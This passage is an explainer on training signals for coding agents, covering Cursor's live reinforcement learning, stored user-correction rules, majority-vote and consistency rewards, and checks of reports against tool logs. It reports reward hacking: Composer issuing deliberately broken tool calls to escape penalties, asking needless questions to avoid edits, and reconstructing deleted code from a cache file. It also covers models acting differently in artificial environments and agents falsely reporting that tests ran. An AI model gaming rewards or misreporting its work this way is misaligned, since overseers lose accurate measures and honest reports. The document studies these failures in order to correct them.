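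Rejections told Cursor that the model was interrupting people too often. One remedy is a separate filter that predicts whether the user will accept a suggestion and hides the unlikely ones. Cursor instead built the decision into the reward. In its simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25 and showing nothing earns 0. If the user would accept with probability p, a suggestion earns on average:

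0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

A suggestion with a 40 per cent chance of being accepted therefore earns 0.15 on average, and one with a 10 per cent chance earns −0.15. The model does best by staying silent whenever the chance is below 25 per cent. Rewards of 1 − t for an accepted suggestion and −t for a rejected one would set the threshold at t. Cursor's actual reward also depends on the length of a suggestion and on jumps to other places in the code.

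To improve the model, Cursor estimates which change in its parameters would raise the average reward. The policy gradient theorem gives the answer:

gradient of the average reward = average of (reward × gradient of the log-probability of the action)

The trainer takes a large sample of moments when the model showed a suggestion or stayed silent, multiplies each reward by the direction of change in the model's parameters that would have made that choice more likely, and averages the results. COACH's update has the same form, with a rating in place of the reward.

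The average must be taken over choices the current model makes. Each update changes those choices, so the old sample no longer represents the model. A trainer can reweight old choices by how likely the new model is to make them, as GRPO does with its probability ratio, but reweighting can't show how users would react to a suggestion they have never seen. So Cursor releases the new model, collects new reactions and repeats. When Cursor published its account, each round took one and a half to two hours.

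Cursor reports that the resulting model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions and that users accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate. If both figures refer to the same amount of typing, the number of accepted suggestions barely changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and the model had mostly stopped making suggestions that people would have rejected.

### Composer's five-hour cycle

A coding agent is harder to score this way because no single key press accepts or rejects its work. Cursor described its solution in March 2026, according to the news report *Cursor Adds Self-Hosted Agents and Real-Time RL*.

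Jackson and colleagues start each round by collecting billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current version of Composer. Software in the editor records how people respond, and a data pipeline turns the responses into rewards. The trainer uses these to update all the model's weights. The new version must then pass a set of evaluations, including Cursor's own CursorBench, because an update from live data can make the model worse in unexpected ways. If it passes, Cursor releases it and starts the next round. A round takes about five hours, short enough that nearly all the data come from the version being trained. The signal is still noisy, so each update needs a large batch to make progress.

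Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 by giving different versions to different users of Auto, the setting in which the editor chooses the model.

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| The agent's edit stays in the codebase | +2.28% |
| The user sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Latency | −10.3% |

The company published its own figures without baselines, sample sizes or margins of error. The three measures may also affect one another, since a faster agent probably annoys people less. And if the reward includes kept edits and complaints, the first two rows show that training changed the measures it targeted. An independent measure, such as the number of bugs people later found in the kept edits, would be better evidence of code quality.

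### Two ways to avoid a bad score

Composer also found ways to avoid penalties without doing better work. The first involved broken tool calls. Tool calls have to follow a fixed format, and Cursor had been discarding every example with an invalid call. Composer learned to issue a broken call on purpose when it was likely to fail at a task. The example was then discarded, so Composer wasn't penalized for the failure.

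Discarding an example doesn't reward it, and Cursor doesn't explain how the habit arose. Probably, most valid attempts at hard tasks failed, so each update made valid calls less likely. Because the probabilities of all possible actions must sum to one, the probability they lost went to other actions, likely including broken calls, which were the only kind of failure that carried no penalty. Tab's reward deliberately includes a similar way to avoid a penalty, since showing no suggestion earns 0, which is better than showing one the user will probably reject. In Composer's case it was accidental and didn't help users get the task done. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as negative examples.

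In the second exploit, which looked more like good behaviour, Composer began to put off risky edits by asking the user for clarification. Part of the reward depended on the edits it made, so a risky edit could lose points but a question could not. Cursor does want Composer to ask questions when a request is ambiguous, but a quirk in the reward meant that the incentive to ask never reversed, and the share of responses with edits fell steeply. Cursor noticed the fall through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise the behaviour, but it has not published the change.

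RLIF's reward has a similar weakness. If a robot gets the best possible score by avoiding interventions, it can do so by standing still, unless the supervisor also intervenes when it is idle.

Jackson and colleagues accept that live training offers more places to cheat, since every stage between the user and the reward can contain a mistake, but they argue that cheating is harder to get away with. In a simulated environment, an agent that cheats gets a higher score, and nothing outside the benchmark shows that the score is wrong. Live users want their work done and will object if it isn't, and their objections serve as bug reports for each attempted cheat.

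The argument's proponents themselves say that it holds only if the reward captures what users want. Neither exploit required Composer to fool a user. Someone who received a broken call or a needless question could see that no work had been done, but the reward did not account for this. Cursor says it discovered the second exploit by monitoring edit rates. Monitoring can also expose exploits in simulated environments. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes how monitoring tools caught a later model reconstructing deleted code from a leftover cache file during training on artificial tasks. Live users provide evidence against a bad reward, but someone still has to look for it.

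### What later accounts add

Cursor uses live training to supplement other methods. In *A technical report on Composer 2*, Rush describes two main phases of training, further pretraining on code followed by large-scale reinforcement learning in a close imitation of the Cursor environment. In Sequoia Capital's interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, two engineers explain why live users can't replace the second phase. Federico Cassano leads research on Composer 2 at Cursor, and Dmytro Dzhulgakov works at Fireworks, which supplied infrastructure for the training.

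Their main technical reason is that a user makes a request only once. In simulation, a trainer can run 16 or 128 attempts at the same task, but a live session yields one. GRPO needs several attempts to compare, so the trainer has to use another method, which gives a less precise signal. Live updates also leave processors idle while the data come in. A failed experiment in simulation wastes some computing time, while one on a live user gives that person a bad experience. And people won't use a poor model, so it never collects the feedback that would improve it. Dzhulgakov considers live training a welcome extra.

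Cassano says he wants more of it because models sometimes detect that they are in an artificial environment and try tricks there that they don't use in production. He gives no measurements, and he declined to discuss the reward.

Jackson and colleagues say that users usually react to Composer's edits within an hour. If tasks get longer and agents work alone for several hours, users will react less often, but each reaction will be to a finished piece of work, which they can judge more clearly than a single edit.

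All of this uses the evaluative part of a correction. For Composer 2.5, Cursor added a method that trains on directions:

1. The trainer picks a message in a long episode where the model could have done better, such as a call to a tool that doesn't exist.
2. It inserts a short hint at that point, such as a list of the available tools.
3. The model, with the hint in view, computes new probabilities for what to write. The wrong tool becomes less likely and a valid one more likely.
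4. Training moves the probabilities that the model gives without the hint towards those it gives with it, for that message only.

The reward for the whole episode still applies, but the hint applies exactly where the mistake happened. Cursor does not say that its hints come from users, but the method would work equally well with a user's correction such as "Fix the one in the booking form".

Corrections can also change the reward function itself. *Introducing SWE-Check* (Feng, Ling and colleagues, 2026) describes a bug-finding agent trained by Cognition and Applied Compute. Staff who tried early versions complained of false alarms, so the developers changed the reward to put more weight on precision, the share of reported bugs that are real. They also measured how long people waited before switching to something else, and set a penalty for slowness that rises with the share of users who would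 already have left. No individual complaint changed the score of an individual episode. This protects training from one person's odd reaction but loses whatever was particular to that person's case.

### Corrections as stored rules

Some corrections should not change the model. One user may want temporary files deleted after every task while another wants them kept, and updating the shared weights would impose one preference on both. *TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) turns corrections into written rules for the user who made them, without changing the weights.

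When a user objects, the system uses a language model in the background to determine whether the message states a lasting requirement. "Never change shared functions to fix a single form" would count, but "Fix the one in the booking form" probably would not, since it concerns one task. For a lasting requirement, the system records the required behaviour, where it applies and any exceptions, and reconciles the new rule with existing ones. It then tries to write a check, which can be a small program if the rule is simple, or a language model with instructions on what evidence to examine if the rule needs interpretation. Before activating the check, the system tests it on generated examples that a separate model call has labelled without seeing the expected answers. If a clear rule has no reliable check, the system keeps it as advice to the agent.

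In later tasks, the agent sees the rules that apply. The checks run while it works and can block an action or send a reply back for revision. The user's current instructions take precedence over old rules.

The checks exist because agents ignore rules they can read. Zhou and colleagues used 142 corrections from one programmer's sessions over two months to build 19 new tasks with 29 preferences to respect. Six models followed 31.6 per cent of the preferences without being told about the earlier corrections. With Mem0, a general memory system that retrieves relevant past conversations, they followed 42.5 per cent. Showing the models all the rules raised the figure to 55.0 per cent, and adding explicit conditions and checks raised it to 70.1 per cent.

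In a larger experiment that tested the whole process, the agents first worked through tasks with a user who corrected them, and then did new tasks without corrections. The table shows the percentage of responses that violated at least one preference. PGMem, another memory system, was the best of the alternatives.

| Model | Benchmark | No memory | PGMem | TellOnce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | ClawArena | 99.8 | 73.6 | 34.7 |
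| GPT-5.6 Luna | MemoryArena | 56.5 | 36.5 | 13.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | ClawArena | 100.0 | 81.5 | 39.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | MemoryArena | 56.2 | 15.6 | 12.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | ClawArena | 98.8 | 88.1 | 68.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | MemoryArena | 37.8 | 32.7 | 14.5 |

Most of the gains over PGMem are large, but the three-point gain for Sol on MemoryArena is smaller than the variation between users. Task scores hardly changed, so the agents did not follow the rules at the expense of the work. On ClawArena, much of the benefit came from the checks. When Luna had the relevant rules as plain text but no checks, its violation rate was 49.8 per cent.

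This experiment used simulated users in place of real ones, which Jackson and colleagues object to. Each of the three simulated users had a written profile of preferences, conditions and exceptions, and Zhou and colleagues used the same profiles to score the results. A person with a complete and consistent list of preferences is easier to learn from than someone who discovers their preferences along the way. Zhou and colleagues compared the simulation with real correction histories but acknowledge that it cannot reproduce the variety of long-term use. They tested revisions to existing rules mainly in isolation, without users who keep changing their minds.

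Stored rules improved agents' skill less than their adherence to preferences. In a third experiment, on the coding benchmark SWE-Together, a simulated user pointed out faults in the agent's solutions to 60 tasks, and the agent then attempted 49 new ones. Before any new feedback, Luna's first attempts scored 38.2 for quality with stored rules and 36.4 without them, while Sol's scored 38.6 with the rules and 37.0 without. By the end of a full conversation about each task, the rules had put Luna 0.6 points ahead of its score without memory and Sol 5.4 points ahead.

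## The view that an agent's contradictions can be penalised without labels

People have to supply corrections, and a person or a system has to write outcome checks. Supporters of contradiction signals want a score that needs neither corrections nor outcome checks. Two conflicting statements cannot both be true, so a conflict shows that there is an error even when nobody knows the right answer. A trainer can search any stored episode for conflicts using only computation.

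A trainer can sometimes work out the minimum number of errors. Suppose eight attempts at a question with one right answer give 12 three times, 9 twice, and 14, 21 and 30 once each. At most one of these values is right, and the most common appears three times, so at least five attempts are wrong.

Logic alone does not show where the error is. The right answer could be 12, 9 or a number that no attempt gave. To turn conflicts into a reward, a trainer has to assume which side to trust, and the methods differ mainly in that assumption.

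### What can conflict with what

| What the trainer compares | Example from an agent | What the comparison needs from the environment |
|---|---|---|
| Answers from repeated attempts | Asked how many bookings have the wrong date, an agent answers 12 in one attempt and 9 in another | Nothing |
| Steps across attempts | Halfway through one attempt, the agent's reasoning favours the answer of another attempt, and it later changes course | Nothing, but the trainer needs the model's probabilities |
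| Judgments bound by a logical rule | A judge model finds that an edit breaks the rule against changing shared code, then finds that the same edit breaks no rule | Nothing |
| A program and tests by the same model | The agent's date function fails a test that the agent wrote | A sandbox to run both |
| A report and the tool log | The agent reports that all tests ran, but the log lists a skipped module | The log |

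In every row, the agent may need an environment to do the task, but only the last two comparisons use something from it. Comparing answers works best when a task ends in a number or a name. Two patches with different text may both fix a bug, so a difference in their text isn't a contradiction. To find a conflict, a trainer would have to run both patches on the same dates and compare the results, which again requires a sandbox.

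Contradictions also occur within a single attempt. *SHIELDA* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists contradictory reasoning among 36 kinds of failure in agent systems and defines it as asserting both a claim and its negation across steps or turns. The remedies it cites are applied while the agent runs. One ranks outputs lower if they contain logical reversals, and another looks for conflicting premises before the agent acts. A trainer could use the same detection methods after the episode to lower its reward.

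### Rewarding the most common answer

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, turned agreement between attempts into a training reward. TTRL stands for test-time reinforcement learning, which here means training a model on the questions it will be tested on, without giving it the answers. If aᵢ is the answer from attempt i, the reward is:

- majority answer y* = the value that occurs most often among a₁, …, a_N
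- reward of attempt i = 1 if aᵢ = y*, and 0 otherwise

Later methods such as *TTVS* (2026) use the same formula. In the example with eight answers, the three attempts that answered 12 get 1 and the other five get 0. Under GRPO, the advantages are +1.29 and −0.77. Whether these rewards are correct depends on the true answer, which the trainer doesn't know:

| True answer | Correct rewards | J |
|---|---|---|
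| 12 | 8 of 8 | 1 |
| 9 | 3 of 8 | −0.5 |
| 31, which no attempt gave | 5 of 8 | – |

In the last row, the majority answer is wrong but most of the rewards are still correct, because the answers 9, 14, 21 and 30 are also wrong and get 0. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit" and use it to explain why the method works on hard questions. When one of their models began training on AIME 2024, a set of competition maths problems, the majority answer was right for only 37 per cent of the questions, but 92 per cent of the rewards were correct. The model's wrong answers were so scattered that the most common answer made up only 16.6 per cent of all responses.

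The 92 per cent figure overstates how good the signal is. When the majority answer is wrong, the only correct rewards are the zeros given to other wrong answers. Every reward of 1 goes to the wrong majority answer and makes it more likely. Training helps overall only if the gains on questions where the majority is right outweigh this harm.

In the experiments it usually did. Zuo and colleagues sampled 64 responses to each question for the vote and trained on 32 of them with GRPO. The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after training for their six main models. MATH-500 contains mathematics problems of mixed difficulty, and GPQA-Diamond contains graduate-level science questions.

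| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.7 → 15.8 | 32.7 → 73.0 | 24.9 → 26.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.9 → 23.3 | 60.5 → 80.5 | 31.8 → 33.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 → 46.7 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

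The models improved beyond their original votes. On AMC, another competition set, the smallest model's average score ended more than 20 points above the score from a vote among 16 of its original responses. Zuo and colleagues explain that better answers produce better votes, which then provide better rewards. On MATH-500, training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on votes worked almost as well as training it on the true answers. Training on one benchmark also raised its scores on the others, so it had not just memorised the test answers.

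Some of the gain probably has little to do with reasoning. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 25.9 per cent of the easiest problems in MATH-500 and 22.3 per cent of the hardest, so difficulty hardly affected its score. Its responses to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, with a limit of 3,072. After training on those problems, it solved 71.2 per cent of them and averaged 624 tokens. Many of the early failures were probably responses that rambled or never gave a readable answer, and a vote can correct that without improving the model's mathematics.

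Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Questioning Language Models*, had a model write its own problems and trained it to solve them with the majority-vote reward. In a comparison run, they rewarded the format of its answers instead. On linear equations, accuracy rose from 44.0 to 55.3 per cent with the format reward and to 60.0 with the vote, so format could account for most of the gain. On three-digit multiplication, accuracy rose from 79.1 to 82.6 per cent with the format reward and to 94.8 with the vote, so the vote contributed much more on that task.

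The gains on GPQA-Diamond were small, and one model got worse. Its questions are multiple-choice, so wrong answers have few ways to differ and lucky hits are rarer. Many agent decisions also have few options. An agent that has to blame either the booking form's function or the shared one has only two, and if most attempts choose wrongly, every reward is wrong.

Zuo and colleagues leave agent tasks to future work. They also found that the method depends on the model's prior knowledge, with gains on MATH-500 shrinking from 45 points on the easiest problems to 17 on the hardest. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows how a popular wrong answer can win more votes each round and proposes checking the votes with a tool. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites reports of training collapse.

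### Rewarding reasoning that does not waver

A vote on final answers ignores how each attempt reached its answer. In *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) divided attempts at mathematics and general-knowledge questions into steps and measured, after each step, which of the sampled final answers the model was closest to giving. Correct attempts usually settled on their final answer early, while incorrect ones switched between answers for longer.

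The measurement uses the model's own probabilities. At each step, the trainer appends a candidate answer y to the reasoning so far and calculates:

distance to y = −(average log-probability of the tokens in y)

The shorter the distance, the more readily the model would give that answer at that point. Zhang and colleagues derive two quantities from these distances, for an attempt with T states numbered from 0 to T − 1:

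- consistency = the share of states at which the attempt's own final answer is the nearest
- volatility = the number of the last state at which another answer is nearer, divided by T

If an attempt has eight states and another answer is nearer only at states 0 and 1, its consistency is 6/8 = 0.75 and its volatility is 1/8 = 0.125. If another answer is instead nearer at states 0, 1, 3 and 5, consistency falls to 4/8 = 0.5 and volatility rises to 5/8 = 0.625.

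The simplest reward would subtract volatility from consistency and average the result over all attempts with the same answer. If both attempts reached the same answer, this would give (0.625 − 0.125) ÷ 2 = 0.25. Zhang and colleagues worried that one unusual attempt could distort this average, so their method, CoVo, treats each attempt as an arrow whose length is its consistency and whose angle, in radians, is its volatility. The reward is the length of the arrows' sum divided by the number of arrows. For the two attempts it is:

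½ × √[(0.75 cos 0.125 + 0.5 cos 0.625)² + (0.75 sin 0.125 + 0.5 sin 0.625)²] ≈ 0.61

The arrows penalise volatility less than the subtraction does, because they mainly penalise differences in volatility among attempts that reach the same answer. If all those attempts have the same volatility, the arrows point the same way and the reward is the average consistency, however high the volatility is. If only one attempt reached an answer, the reward is also just that attempt's consistency.

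CoVo adds a curiosity reward for less predictable steps to keep the attempts different enough to compare. This matters because an agent that always answered "0" would also be perfectly consistent. Zhang and colleagues criticise majority voting for rewarding that shortcut, but the consistency measure alone would not prevent it either.

They trained on a separate set of questions without using the answers. The table gives the percentage correct on MATH-500 for two models that their developers had already trained to follow instructions.

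| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|
| No further training, with worked examples in the prompt | 48.2 | 65.4 |
| GRPO with the true answers | 51.8 | 67.4 |
| Majority vote | 51.0 | 67.8 |
| CoVo | 51.2 | 68.2 |

CoVo answered one more question in 500 correctly than majority voting did with the first model, and two more with the second. Both label-free rewards did about as well as training with true answers, which supports the claim that labels aren't needed here, but choosing one over the other made almost no difference. The improvements are much smaller than those in Zuo and colleagues' experiments, partly because the models trained on different questions from those they were tested on, and probably also because they could already present an answer properly.

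Agents would pose a further problem. A mathematics question contains all the information needed to answer it, so an early lean towards the right answer can reflect understanding. But an agent looking for a bug has to open files before it can know the cause. If its reasoning favours the final answer before it has seen the relevant file, it is guessing, and CoVo would reward the guess. An agent that suspects the shared function, reads it and then correctly blames the booking form would score lower for having changed its mind.

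### Judges that contradict their own rulings

Judge models contradict themselves too, which affects every agent they score. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) asked judges whether a chatbot's response broke any of 57 rules, adapted from the behaviour rules that OpenAI publishes for its models. In one case, a chatbot told a parent that melatonin is generally safe for a 10-year-old and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5, a model from Anthropic, reported a violation when it was given only the rule against giving regulated advice, but reported none when it was given all 57 rules together.

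Breaking one rule means breaking the set, so these two verdicts conflict. Liao and colleagues score "no" as 0, "unsure" as ½ and "yes" as 1, and call a judge inconsistent on a response if:

verdict on the whole set ≠ highest verdict on any single rule

On 500 conversations, the inconsistency rates of six judge models rose from roughly 10 to 30 per cent with two rules to 40 to 80 per cent with all 57. The judges were almost always more lenient when they saw the whole set. Random variation explains little of this, since taking the typical verdict from five repeated judgments gave similar rates. The judges read individual rules differently when other rules surrounded them, rather than combining their findings badly. When they had to rule on each of the 57 rules in one reply, their overall verdict nearly always matched their individual rulings.

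A contradiction of this kind does not show which verdict is right. Liao and colleagues trained the whole-set verdict to match the single-rule verdicts, and say that the opposite direction would be equally valid. They first tried supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate examples. Examples of consistent reasoning were hard to collect because the models were so often inconsistent, and models trained on them generalised poorly to new conversations.

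GRPO needs no examples, only a score for what the model produces. The trainer asks the original model about each rule twice, in separate calls, and estimates how likely each verdict is. The reward for a whole-set verdict is the probability that it equals the highest single-rule verdict:

- reward for "yes" = 1 − product over all rules of P(not yes)
- reward for "unsure" = product of P(not yes) − product of P(no)
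- reward for "no" = product of P(no)

Suppose the model answers "no" twice on the first of three rules, "yes" and "no" on the second, and "unsure" and "no" on the third. The product of P(not yes) is 1 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, and the product of P(no) is 1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. A verdict of "yes" therefore scores 0.5, while "unsure" and "no" score 0.25 each.

Smaller rewards encourage the judge to give a verdict on every rule and an overall verdict that agrees with its own list. The judge could also become consistent by changing its verdicts on single rules, so Liao and colleagues add a penalty that keeps those verdicts close to the original model's.

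Training reduced the inconsistency of the judge, Google's Gemma-4-31B, from 70.9 to 37.5 per cent on conversations outside the training set. As intended, it changed 36.4 per cent of verdicts on the whole set of rules but only 3.7 per cent of verdicts on single rules. The judge's average reasoning about the whole set also grew from 1,600 to 2,200 tokens.

The same method made a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, much more consistent, but it ended up answering "yes" to almost everything. The definition makes this more likely, because finding a single violation is enough to make "yes" the consistent verdict. Suppose a judge has an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly finding a violation of each rule. With 57 rules, it would find at least one violation in 1 − 0.95⁵⁷ ≈ 95 per cent of responses that break no rule. Answering "yes" to nearly every response would then be consistent, but a judge that always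 answers "yes" provides no training signal.

Liao and colleagues did not test whether a more consistent judge trains a better model, but they did show that the rules themselves can cause contradictions. They kept the judge the same and had a language model revise the rules. The two best revisions, which specified priorities and exceptions, resolved the inconsistency in 17.8 and 21.4 per cent of new conversations and created it in 4 per cent. Penalising the judge for contradictions like these does not correct the rules that caused them.

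### A program against tests by the same model

Code allows a stricter comparison because it can be run. If a model writes both a function and its tests, a failed test shows that the function or the test is wrong. Chen and colleagues use this check instead of the majority vote for programming problems. One copy of the model, the proposer, writes a problem with five tests, and another, the solver, writes a program. The solver's reward is the share of tests its program passes. The proposer's reward is 1 if the program passes some tests but not all, and 0 otherwise.

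Chen and colleagues chose not to have the proposer supply the right answer. In their experiments, both roles share the same weights, so there is no reason to trust one over the other, and their agreement is unreliable evidence. They expect tests to work better for programs because checking what a program does is often easier than writing it.

The proposer earns nothing from tests that the solver always passes, which discourages easy agreement. But nothing checks that the tests are right. Suppose both roles misread 03/04/2026 as 4 March. The proposer writes a test that expects 4 March, and the solver's program passes it. If the program fails one of the other four tests, the proposer gets its full reward and the solver gets 0.8, part of it for the shared mistake. The proposer can guarantee such a failure by including a test that is impossible to pass.

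Accuracy on 123 problems from Codeforces, a competitive programming site, still rose from 32.0 to 39.1 per cent, or about nine more problems solved. The model's tests must have been right often enough to help with short exercises.

*Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses labels to prevent shared mistakes. Each training task comes with reference tests that the method treats as correct. The model writes several programs and several additional tests, and the trainer runs every program against every test. A program's reward rises with the number of reference tests it passes, but it counts as correct only if it passes all of them. The trainer rewards the model's own tests for distinguishing correct programs from incorrect ones.

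J shows how this works. Suppose the model writes four date functions, of which two pass the reference tests and two read the month first. It also writes three tests:

| Test the model wrote | Correct programs that pass | Incorrect programs that pass | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| 03/04/2026 gives 3 April | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 1 |
| The function returns a date | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 0 |
| 03/04/2026 gives 4 March | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 | −1 |

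A reward for tests that every correct program passes would favour the first two equally. The second is easier to write, and the paper warns that such a reward leads to trivial tests. Rewarding discrimination favours only the first test. It also exposes the shared mistake in the third row, but only because the reference tests have already determined which programs are correct. If the reference tests used only dates such as 25/04/2026, which can't be read month first, the mistake could go undetected.

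### Reports, actions and tool logs

A conflict between a report and a tool log is easier to resolve. The agent wrote the report, but the test runner wrote the log, so when they disagree about whether a module ran, the trainer has good reason to believe the log. In the booking episode, the check would go as follows:

1. Extract the claims that the log can settle. The report contains two, that all tests ran and that all passed.
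2. Find the matching entries. The test runner lists no failures and one skipped module.
3. Mark each claim as supported, contradicted or undecided. The first claim is contradicted.
4. Subtract a penalty for each contradicted claim.

A short program can compare counts if the report has a fixed format. If the report is free text, a language model has to extract the claims, and its errors affect the score. The log also has to be out of the agent's reach, like the tests in Amazon's system.

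The check provides a signal even when the tests don't. If all eight attempts at a task fail and two of them report success, an outcome reward alone gives no update. With a penalty for false reports, GRPO gives those two attempts an advantage of −1.73 and the other six +0.58. A penalty of half a point has almost the same effect here as a hundredth of a point, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. GRPO also reinforces everything else in the six attempts without false reports, including their failed edits, unless the trainer applies the advantage only to the report's tokens.

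An agent could avoid the penalty by claiming less, for example by reporting only "I have made the change", which contradicts no log. A trainer can prevent this by requiring every report to state how many tests ran, failed and were skipped. An agent that admits it ran no tests would still pass the check, as it should, because the check measures honesty about the work, not its quality.

An agent's statements can also conflict with its actions. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, in a small grid with walls, a key and a locked door. The model could see the whole grid at every step. The paper describes three cases in which the model correctly reported, in a separate query, that a direction was blocked, then moved that way and hit the wall.

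In these cases the statement was true and the action was wrong. If a trainer penalised only the mismatch, the agent could avoid the penalty by choosing a better move or by falsely reporting that the way was clear. To reward only the better move, the trainer has to check the statement and the action against the actual position of the wall.

Okcu and colleagues also measure the conflict without asking the model for a report. They estimate its beliefs about its position, the key and the door from its internal activations, and the value it places on each state from its choices. They then calculate:

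belief–action gap = expected value of the best action − expected value of the action taken

Both expectations use the model's estimated beliefs, so the gap is zero when the model acts on those beliefs as well as it could. Over 3,194 decisions, the gap averaged 0.467 when the researchers forced an immediate choice and 0.268 after the model had reasoned. The researchers use the gap to diagnose failures rather than as a reward, and their estimates are too rough to train on as they stand. After the model had reasoned, the fitted values predicted its move in only 45.2 per cent of new cases, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing among four directions.

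## The view that the signals should be combined

The argument for combining the signals is that they have different weaknesses. An outcome check is usually accurate about what it inspects, but it gives only one result for a whole episode. A correction can identify a single faulty line and how to change it, but people give corrections only when they are paying attention. A trainer can look for contradictions in any episode, even one without tests or users. However, a contradiction shows only that something is wrong, and an agent can be consistent and still mistaken.

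The signals also differ in how much information they provide. In an episode of 40 actions, a final pass or fail gives one number, while a judge model that scores every action gives 40. A hint gives far more for the one action it concerns, because the trainer can compare the agent's probabilities with and without the hint at every token. Comparing four possible tokens at each position of a 200-token reply gives 800 numbers.

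In the booking episode, a trainer with the tests, the user's message and the log could keep the credit for finding the relevant code, apply the user's hint at the point of the edit, and penalise only the false sentence in the report. But each added signal brings its own errors, and the trainer has to decide how much weight to give it, so combining signals is worthwhile only if the combination works better than the best single signal.

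### Votes and hints from the same response

OpenClaw-RL, the system in which Wang and colleagues train agents from everyday use, takes two signals from the user reply or tool output that follows an action:

1. The agent acts, and the user or a tool responds.
2. A judge model reads the action and the response and votes +1, 0 or −1. It does this several times, and the majority vote becomes the reward for the action.
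3. The judge also decides whether the response contains a usable correction. "Thanks, looks good" earns a vote but offers nothing to correct. "You should have checked the file first" does, so the judge turns it into a short hint.
4. As in Cursor's method for Composer 2.5, the trainer shows the model the hint and recomputes the probabilities for the reply it had already written.
5. The trainer computes one loss from the vote and another from the hint, adds them with equal weight and updates the model.

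The second loss is a form of on-policy distillation. Distillation trains one model, the student, to match the probabilities of another, the teacher, and "on-policy" means that the student learns on text it wrote itself. Here the teacher is the same model with better information. At each position, the trainer takes the student's k likeliest tokens and calculates for each one:

advantage of a token = its share of the student's probability × clipped change in log-probability

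The share is relative to the k tokens only. The change is the log-probability with the hint minus the log-probability without it, and clipping keeps the change between −C and +C.

Suppose the booking user objects straight after the edit, so that the judge scores the edit. When the agent names the function, the model gives "shared" a probability of 60 per cent and "form" 30 per cent without the hint. With the hint, the probabilities are 10 and 85 per cent. Two other tokens make up the rest in each case. The log-probabilities change by −1.79 and +1.04, which a clip of 1 reduces to −1 and +1. Multiplying these by the probabilities without the hint gives advantages of −0.60 for "shared" and +0.30 for "form". A vote of −1 would also make "shared" less likely, but it would do the same to every other token in the reply and would not indicate that "form" should replace "shared".

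The clip is needed because a hint can change some probabilities enormously. In a tool-use experiment by Wang and colleagues, the agent's responses kept getting longer during training. By the end, half of them hit the length limit without the clip, compared with a fifth with it.

The trainer also chooses among several candidate hints. At each position, it counts how many of the student's k most likely tokens remain among the k most likely when the hint is added, and keeps the hint with the highest total. It selects for this overlap because distillation becomes unstable when the teacher gives high probability to tokens that the student would almost never write. The rule probably rejects some correct hints, because a hint that calls for a completely different reply will score badly.

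### How quickly an agent adapted to its users

Wang and colleagues tested the method on OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own computers, with three simulated users. A student wanted homework answers that did not look machine-written, a teaching assistant wanted detailed grading, and a teacher wanted friendly comments. Each session opened with a request that did not mention the preference. The agent counted as adapted once its first reply satisfied the preference in three consecutive sessions. The table shows how many sessions this took, averaged over the three users and five trials. Cognee, like Mem0, is a memory system.

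| Method | One model shared by all users | A separate model for each user |
|---|---|---|
| Votes and hints | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Votes only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Hints only | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Mem0 | 14.5 | 15.1 |
| Cognee | 14.9 | 15.1 |

The combination adapted faster than either part in both columns. Adaptation from hints alone was slow, which Wang and colleagues attribute to hints being rare, since many responses contain nothing to extract. When each user had a separate model, as someone with a private agent might, the combination only tied with the memory systems. Unlike a retrained model, though, those systems have to add text to later requests.

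Hints helped only when the trainer handled them well. With a larger model, Qwen3-32B, combining hints with votes took about 12.5 sessions when the trainer chose hints by overlap and 16.1 when it chose them at random, slightly more than the 15.8 for votes alone. With the smaller model in the table, comparing the two most likely tokens at each position instead of the top four raised the average from 10.3 to 20.2 sessions, which is also worse than votes alone.

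A language model played the three users in these tests. The student objected to formatting such as bold text and numbered lists, the assistant to grading of fewer than 100 tokens, and the teacher to comments without warm phrases such as "well done!". A short program could check all three preferences. The experiment shows that an agent can learn a fixed preference about style within about ten conversations. The booking user's objection is harder to learn from, because the judge has to understand the code to see what the user meant.

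### Adding votes to the outcome

Where a task has an outcome check, OpenClaw-RL adds its result to the votes:

reward for a step = outcome of the episode + mean of the votes on that step

Suppose a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0. If the judge votes −1, −1 and +1 on an edit in a passing episode, the edit's reward is 1 − 0.33 = 0.67. If it votes +1 three times on an edit in a failed episode, that edit's reward is 0 + 1 = 1. The votes can therefore outweigh the tests at a single step, because the mean vote ranges from −1 to 1 and the outcome only from 0 to 1. Combining the signals also lets a group of eight failed attempts provide a training signal, since the votes on their steps differ.

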